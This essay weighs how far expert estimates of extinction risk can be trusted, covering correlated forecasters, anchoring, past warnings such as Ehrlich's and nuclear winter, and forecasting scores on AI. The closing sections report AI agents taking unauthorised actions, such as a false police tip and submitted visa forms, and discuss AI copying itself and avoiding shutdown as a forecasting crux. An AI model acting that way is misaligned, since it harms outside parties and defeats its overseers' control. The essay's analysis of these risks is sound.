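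Suppose two doctors diagnose patients from the same two tests, whose results correlate at 0.5. One doctor gives the first test twice as much weight as the second, and the other does the reverse. Without random error, their diagnoses would still correlate at 0.93. Even if the test results were uncorrelated, the figure would be 0.8, because each doctor uses both tests. Similarly, two AI researchers can disagree sharply about which arguments matter most and still reach similar estimates, because they consider the same arguments.

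Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who judged the value of real players from a few statistics. When the statistics correlated at 0.27 on average, the judgements correlated at 0.61, and the model had predicted 0.60. When the statistics correlated at 0.74, the judgements correlated at 0.88, and the model had predicted 0.92.

They also considered whether experts agree because good cues all track the truth and must therefore correlate with each other. For a range of examples, they calculated the lowest correlation between experts that the accuracy of the cues would allow. In every example, the correlation their model predicted was at least halfway from that minimum to perfect agreement. So experts can agree much more than their accuracy requires, even though nobody in the model copies anyone or wants a particular answer.

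The model is hard to apply to extinction because an analyst has to know which cues people used and see them judge many cases. The baseball players each judged 40 players in a session. Human extinction is a single case, and forecasters disagree about what should count as a cue. One may think the fate of large mammals after humans arrived is highly relevant to AI, while another thinks it is a loose analogy.

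### Majority votes and track records

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting on a yes-or-no question, where each voter is more likely than not to be right and the voters make their mistakes independently. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. With 105 voters who each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Hedden's argument for trusting clusters starts from similar assumptions.

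If the 105 voters split into five groups of 21 and everyone in a group copies its leader, only the five leaders are effectively voting. The majority is then right about 68% of the time.

Shared evidence can have a similar effect without any copying. Suppose all 105 voters see the same evidence, which is misleading one time in five. Each voter has a 70% chance of being right if the evidence is good and a 20% chance if it is misleading, so each is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%). But the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and adding voters would not improve that.

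Nobody knows how often evidence of this kind misleads people about extinction, because no similar questions have known answers. A vote would also hide most of the disagreement. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% would both vote that AI won't cause extinction.

Analysts can weight experts by their accuracy instead of counting them. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for this in which experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

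Suppose Elena and Felix each answer ten questions. The truth always falls within Elena's range, five times on each side of her middle figure. It falls below Felix's range three times, above it three times, and within it four times, twice on each side of his middle figure. The analyst calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the expert's accuracy score. It is about 55% for Elena and 0.2% for Felix, so her score is about 300 times his. The analyst then multiplies each accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Felix may do better on the second score, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

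Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the question the analyst cares about. The XPT's near-term questions are probably the closest available substitute, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. Weighting the two groups equally for that reason would not settle their eightfold disagreement about extinction from AI. A good score also doesn't show that an expert is independent. Two engineers who rely on the same handbook may both score well and then both repeat one of its errors.

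### Deference and shared anchors

Experts can make their estimates less independent by sensibly learning from each other. Suppose nine colleagues privately put a risk at 1%, and a tenth, Gita, puts it at 10%. The nine respect Gita, so each moves halfway towards her and reports 5.5%. A visitor who averages the ten reports gets about 6%, but the ten private estimates averaged 1.9%. If the visitor then tells other people 6% and they adjust their own estimates, Gita's opinion spreads further, and few of those people will know it began with her.

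Each colleague may have been right to revise their estimate, but they reported only the final number. If they had reported both estimates, 1% before considering Gita's view and 5.5% afterwards, the visitor could have averaged the initial estimates and decided separately how much to trust Gita.

How far an outsider should defer to a whole group depends partly on how its members reached their view. If they began with ordinary opinions and changed them after years of research, that research is a reason to move towards their view. If they held unusual opinions from the start, the outsider has less reason to move, unless the group's unusual assumptions have led to good predictions before. The surveys of effective altruists suggest that a community can contain both kinds of member.

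Published estimates can have the same effect on people who have never met. Four of the seven earlier AI forecasts on the XPT's list, for example, were 5%, and the others were 0.05%, 0 to 10% and 10%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above Ord's 10% for fear of seeming extreme. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had followed the steps of an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, using their own numbers.

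An anchor can make forecasters' views look more alike than they are. Suppose two people would have said 0.1% and 20%, a 200-fold difference, but an anchor of 5% pulls each estimate a third of the way towards it on a logarithmic scale. They will then say about 0.4% and 13%, a 34-fold difference.

It isn't clear that this happened much. The superforecasters had the same list, and their final median was 0.38%, less than a tenth of the most common number on it. Perhaps they resist anchors better than experts do, or perhaps the experts believed something close to 5% anyway. Organisers could find out by showing the list to only a random half of the participants.

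It is also reasonable to learn from earlier estimates if the people who made them studied the subject. But a listener who has already taken the list into account shouldn't count the judgement of an expert who was following it as new evidence.

### Collecting more independent estimates

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by asking for private estimates first, as the XPT did. But a private estimate is not very independent if everyone has just read the same seven numbers. It would be better to hand out such lists after people give their first estimates, then ask again and record both.

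They should then ask people where their estimates came from. Suppose two biologists each base an estimate on 20 reports of laboratory accidents, and 15 of the reports are the same. Together they have seen 25 different reports, not 40. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should combine experts' opinions in cases like this.

If forecasters' sources are known, their estimates can be grouped by source. Suppose that of 12 forecasters, seven rely on one book and say 10%, three rely on a laboratory trial and say 2%, and two rely on the history of epidemics and say 1%. The plain average is 6.5%. Averaging within each group first, and then across the three groups, gives 4.3%. This second method discounts the seven readers too much if they checked the book's arguments carefully, since their agreement would then be worth more than the book alone. It also gives the two who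 rely on the history of epidemics as much weight as each larger group, which they may not deserve. The truth is probably somewhere between the two averages, and a large gap between them means the result depends heavily on the method of averaging.

Recruiting outsiders can help more than recruiting better insiders. Broomell and Budescu credit Robin Hogarth with showing in 1978 that an expert who lowers the average correlation within a group can be worth more than one who is individually more accurate. If ten insiders' errors each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6, the error of their average has a variance of 0.64. Adding an eleventh such insider would lower that by less than 1%. An outsider whose errors have a variance of 1.5 is a worse forecaster than any of the insiders. But if the outsider's errors are unrelated to theirs, giving the outsider about 30% of the weight in the average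 lowers its error variance from 0.64 to 0.45.

An outsider has to know enough about the subject to have an opinion worth including. An outsider whose opinion came from a newspaper interview with an insider would add very little independent evidence.

### An attempt to find what divides the sides

Once people are grouped, the most useful thing to know is which premises separate them. The XPT's organisers tried to find out through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the reasons. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports that 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI took part in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff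 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of these participants, so they may have shared more sources than 11 randomly chosen experts would.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments well.

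After the discussion, the sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about as much as before on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Since the gap remained after so much discussion, misunderstanding can't explain much of it.

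The participants also looked for cruxes, which were mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. A good crux has to be important and reasonably likely to go either way. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. If it didn't, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to about 23%. For a typical pair, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

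Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Confident sceptics should therefore expect most near-term news to leave their estimates about the same.

The two sides agreed on more than one might expect. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

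Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to general beliefs about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Members of each group largely shared a starting point, so a listener will learn more from examining the two starting points than from counting the 11 people on each side.

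The participants' estimates also depended on their peers' views. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if they did and at 0.02% if they didn't. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The group's estimate would be 6% or 32%, depending on the answer. The alignment researchers' opinions made no difference to the median sceptic's estimate.

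Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they allow that some may defer to their peers. Either way, if all 11 sceptics raised their estimates in the same month, a listener should ask whether each had a separate reason or all shared the same one. Asking the same 22 people again would be informative, since they gave their forecasts when GPT-4 was new.

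### Which way the discount moves an estimate

Listeners who learn that experts aren't independent should become less certain and move back only towards their starting estimate of the danger, as they should with biased experts. People are often tempted to go further and treat the danger as imaginary.

Suppose a listener starts with an estimate of 1% that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Fifteen experts then give answers that average 10% on a logarithmic scale, and each expert could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The listener can treat the starting estimate as one more judge. If the experts' errors are independent, the result is

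(1 × log 1% + 15 × log 10%) / 16 = log 8.7%,

and it could easily be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the 15 experts count as only 1.6 judges. The listener's estimate is then about 4%, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of about 4.

A critic who thinks the right answer is 0.01% needs a separate argument for starting below 1%. The listener also has to check that the 1% didn't come from the same experts, perhaps through a book or podcast. If it did, the listener would be counting their opinion twice.

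If the 15 experts had been reassuring and given an average of 0.1%, a listener who treated them as independent would have arrived at about 0.12%. With errors that correlate at 0.6, the listener should arrive at about 0.24%, so discounting these experts doubles the listener's estimate of the risk.

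## Checking the record of past warnings and reassurances

Even if listeners can't tell how independent a group of experts is, they can check how the group's earlier predictions turned out. Depending on how accurate the group was on similar questions, its record is a reason to trust people whose motives look doubtful or to discount people who are plainly sincere. But the record is easy to misread when the predictions are about catastrophes.

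### Why old warnings look worse than they were

People remember warnings that failed, and often remember them as more confident than they were. The biologist Paul Ehrlich once said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000, which implies a probability of 50%. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, an obituary from 2026, quotes the end of the remark without the odds, which makes it a flat prediction. The forecast still counts against him, but it falls well short of a refutation, because someone who was sure England would survive gave only twice as much probability to what happened.

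Collections of failed warnings have the same problem as other hand-picked examples. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, includes a prediction from 1970 that at least three quarters of all animal species would be extinct by 1995. The prediction was badly wrong, but a reader would need to know how many warnings scientists gave in those years, and how confidently, before drawing a conclusion about warnings in general.

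A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals, and the worst damage never happened. Scientists had measured the thinning ozone by then, so few people call this a false alarm. With other dangers, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

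Suppose an advocate says that each of ten unrelated dangers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a critic says 0.1%. The advocate's forecasts imply a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of no disasters, and the critic's imply 99%. If no disaster happens, the likelihood ratio is about 2.8 in the critic's favour. But if the advocate said the risk would fall to 1% once governments acted, and they did act, the advocate's forecasts imply a 90% chance of no disasters and the ratio is only 1.1.

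Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Every past prediction of extinction that we can review has therefore failed, however good the forecasters were. Surviving until 2100 would also tell us little about whose forecast is right today. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, and one who puts it at 0.1% gives survival a 99.9% chance, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Some philosophers would say it favours neither, since only survivors can make the comparison.

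Reassurances have also been wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs.

### Ehrlich's forecasts and his bet

Ehrlich is the critics' best example of someone who warned of several dangers and was wrong about more than one. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. According to Reason, the death rate instead fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023, while the population more than doubled. Undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% of the population around 1970 to about 8% in 2024.

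Better crops and farming methods fed the extra people, but Ehrlich can't claim the famines as a prevented disaster, because he had written that they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

The Ehrlichs' warning was less eccentric than it now sounds. Down To Earth notes that the chemist C. P. Snow and the oceanographer Roger Revelle also feared that population would outgrow the food supply. The Ehrlichs drew on two 1948 bestsellers that owed much to Thomas Malthus, who had made the argument in 1798. A listener in 1968 who treated all these people's views as independent evidence would have been overconfident, because they shared a line of reasoning.

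Ehrlich also agreed with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned that the world would run short of minerals and other resources. The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. He offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let Ehrlich choose the materials.

With help from two colleagues, Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. In 1980 he and Simon agreed on an imaginary purchase of $1,000 worth of the metals. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

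Most textbooks on environmental economics describe the bet, and people in some parts of the political spectrum treat the result as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him. Metal prices also depend on wars, recessions, cartels and speculation, so price changes over a single decade are a poor measure of scarcity.

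This doesn't show that Ehrlich was right. The 99 periods overlap heavily (1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years), so the data contain only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin tossed ten times will come up heads at least six times about 38% of the time. The choice of end date also matters. The last period, from 1998 to 2008, was the best for Ehrlich, and Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that Simon would have won a bet covering the whole twentieth century.

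The bet was weak evidence. If Simon had a 60% chance of winning under his own theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, his win had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise someone's confidence in Simon's theory from 50% to 60%. The famine forecast is much stronger evidence against Ehrlich because it was specific, confident and far from what happened.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, including one that 2002–2004 would be warmer on average than 1992–1994, which it was. Simon refused them all. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* reports that he said they weren't really about human well-being. The distinction was reasonable, because the world can get warmer while people live longer. But his refusal also means that the famous bet was just one of many possible bets, the one both men happened to accept, and that the public remembers the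 reassuring half of the record better.

Ehrlich's errors don't by themselves show motivated reasoning. Famine and resource exhaustion both follow from the premise that demand grows faster than supply, so his two failed predictions are closer to one mistake than to two. He also bet money against an opponent on a prediction with a fixed date, which many advocates never do. His later view of *The Population Bomb* is more suspicious. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future, when forty years of falling death rates should have made them at least a little less pessimistic.

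Liberal and conservative critics agree that Paul Ehrlich's record is poor. HotNews.ro's *Paul Ehrlich, cercetătorul care a speriat planeta cu cartea sa explozivă* quotes the liberal *Los Angeles Times* as saying that he was wrong about everything, and reports a similar verdict from the conservative *National Review*. After a leading scientific journal praised him as a visionary, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that his vision had included American help for a campaign of forced sterilisation in India. A false alarm can do serious harm if people act on it, which is a reason to demand better evidence for drastic measures than for modest ones.

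### The dispute over nuclear winter

Ehrlich also warned of nuclear winter. In December 1983 the journal *Science* published an article by five scientists, including the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and the astronomer Carl Sagan, about what nuclear war would do to the climate. Ehrlich and other biologists wrote in an accompanying article that they could not exclude the extinction of humanity.

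Turco, Sagan and their colleagues reasoned that burning cities would produce huge amounts of soot. Some of it would rise above the clouds, where rain couldn't wash it out, and block sunlight for months. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could drop to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons might have large effects if the bombs fell on cities. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it had no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the land.

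Critics soon accused them of letting disarmament politics drive the science. Sagan had described the findings in *Parade*, a popular magazine, about two months before the article appeared in *Science*. In *Foreign Affairs* he argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. In 1986 the physicist Russell Seitz attacked the work in *The National Interest* as politics presented as science.

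That year Schneider, who later offered Simon the new bets, and his colleague Starley Thompson published results from a model with winds, oceans and seasons. The cooling was much smaller, more like autumn than winter, and they judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely. They also found little support for a sharp threshold, the part of the argument most useful to supporters of disarmament. In 1990 the original five scientists published a revised estimate that a summer war would cool northern land by an average of 10 to 20°C, which would still destroy harvests.

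A wish for disarmament could explain why Sagan publicized results from such a simple model, and why he put so much weight on the threshold. Simple models are also a normal way to begin studying a new problem, though. And that wish doesn't explain why the same scientists lowered their estimate, or why the best-known correction came from Schneider, who was hardly inclined to play down environmental dangers.

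Sagan publicly tested part of the idea in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of Asia. On television, the physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would stay low and soon wash out. Singer was closer to the truth, and Sagan later called his forecast a mistake in one of his books. The episode didn't settle what would happen after a war, because burning oil wells in a desert differ from burning cities, but it was a fair test of how well Sagan could judge where smoke would go.

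Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that if a large war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, the world would cool by 7 to 8°C on average, with effects lasting more than a decade. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed for such a war. The amount of cooling depends largely on how much of a city would burn and how high the fires would lift the soot. A 2025 review by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, found important gaps in the data and models, from the fires to the effects on food.

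The first estimates of how severe a nuclear winter would be were too high, but the danger may still be grave, and there has been no nuclear war large enough to test them. Neither side can fairly count nuclear winter as a false alarm or a vindicated warning.

### When the same people offer reassurance

The best-known argument that infers motive from a cluster of shared views is made against people who played dangers down. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a few physicists, mainly Singer, Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, through disputes about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. In each dispute, at least one of them said that the evidence was too uncertain to justify regulation. Oreskes and Conway conclude that the men, who had built their careers during the Cold War, opposed regulation because they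 saw it as a step towards socialism.

The clustering alone is suspicious, because evidence about lung disease has no bearing on the chemistry of the ozone layer. But it has innocent explanations. The men might have demanded strong proof of everything, or shared a belief that scientists working for regulators exaggerate. Companies might also have selected scientists who already had doubts.

Besides the clustering, Oreskes and Conway use documents as evidence. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal papers, which show that the companies planned to prolong doubt. They also show that Seitz helped direct a research programme worth about $45 million for the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds. The physicists' writings reveal some of their political aims. For example, in a report that attacked the evidence on second-hand smoke, Singer and a co-author warned that without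 clear limits on regulation, the government's control over people's lives would be almost unlimited.

These documents are good evidence of the companies' strategy and the men's politics, but weaker evidence of what the physicists were thinking, since someone who sincerely thought the science was poor could have written the same sentences and accepted the same money. The documents also vary from case to case. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors went through the records of a 1983 report on carbon dioxide that Nierenberg had chaired, and argued that it reflected what most climate scientists thought at the time and that Oreskes was wrong to read it as an expression of his politics.

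A charge of motivated reasoning against people who warn must meet the same standard, so it needs more than a list of names. The Dossier shows that some people worry about both climate change and AI, but it attributes a wish for central control to them without documents that show it. The case against Sagan is stronger because he published his policy aims while the science was still new, though he did so openly and under his own name. Cremer's account of colleagues who urged her not to publish criticism is also the right kind of evidence, although it is one side's testimony about one paper.

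The closest equivalent to the tobacco papers would be correspondence in which advocates or their funders chose a conclusion first and then looked for research to support it. Outsiders are unlikely to see such letters even if they exist. The tobacco papers became public only through years of litigation. The absence of such letters from the public record is therefore only slight evidence that advocates are innocent, but critics still can't use assumptions about what the letters would say as evidence against them.

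Medical research, not evidence of motive, settled whether smoking was dangerous. Fred Singer had much the same politics when he was wrong about second-hand smoke as when he was roughly right about the smoke from Kuwait's oil fires.

### How recent forecasts have scored

Historical cases depend on who selects them. Tournaments avoid this, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and score everyone on the same ones. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported results for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. The forecasters had been far too cautious about AI. This table shows how likely they had thought the results that AI systems actually achieved:

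| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on every line, but the four results weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would miss all of them. Counting them as a single surprise gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would give about 65.

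Evidence beyond the XPT also raises doubts about superforecasters' judgement of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

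Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

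The experts were less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, but the pattern suggests that experts may expect more from the technology they study, which could have made their AI forecasts more accurate by luck. The pattern also doesn't look like general pessimism, since a pessimistic climate expert would be unlikely to overestimate progress in carbon capture.

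Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. People can do well on a short-run record like this mostly by expecting little to happen, so it is a poor test of anyone who warns about a rare disaster.

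Even so, calm people didn't have better records. The institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of several long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Neither critics nor advocates can use this result to show that the worried participants were bad or good forecasters. But the comparison had little chance of finding a difference, because even the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, and 38 questions are not many for telling skill from luck.

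More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one. With so few problems the score is imprecise,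 but it was still more than double the median expert's forecast for 2026.

The panel's forecasts for 2026 went much the same way. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the panel's survey began in April, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

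Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The people who had underestimated AI most changed their answers most, as unbiased forecasters should. But three quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than a point, and the question was about how much AI would matter, not whether it would do harm.

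*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a wider range of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had been the most cautious, experts less so, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these executives say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI appears to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the proof. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it pure fantasy.

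Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030 and he chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own failures, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He also says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

Together these results undermine the reassurance that people who worry about AI have been taken in by hype about how fast it is improving. That matters because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly. But the results don't confirm the warnings, because someone can predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

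### What agents did without permission in 2026

Incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, come closer to testing the warnings. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on unintended actions that its AI model Claude had taken during tests and everyday use inside the company. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarises news coverage of the report, says that Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and submitted 20 forms on a US government website for visa applications. Anthropic said it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

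These incidents bear out the specific warning that agents with access to real systems would take serious actions nobody had authorised, and the warning that testing an agent can itself do harm if the test isn't sealed off. They also count against the view that AI is a tool that does only what its users ask.

How much they support the larger warnings depends on the rival explanation. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might have given incidents like these a 95% chance of happening by 2026. Someone who thought agents would reliably follow instructions might have said 20%, so the likelihood ratio between them is nearly 5. But a third person, who regards agents as ordinary unreliable software, might have said 90%. Between the first person and the third, the ratio is barely above 1. (All three probabilities are invented.)

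A false tip and some unfinished visa forms don't show what goal Claude had, if any. An agent that misunderstood its task, or mistook a real website for part of a test, could leave the same traces as one with a goal of its own. The incidents also don't show whether an AI would resist correction, since Anthropic could respond by cutting off access. The number of incidents means little by itself, because a company that searches its records more carefully will find more of them.

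The adversarial collaboration's question about whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown is a better test, because the participants wrote down in advance how much each answer would change their views. Nobody appears to have done that for false police tips or visa forms, so advocates and critics can both say afterwards that they had expected what happened.
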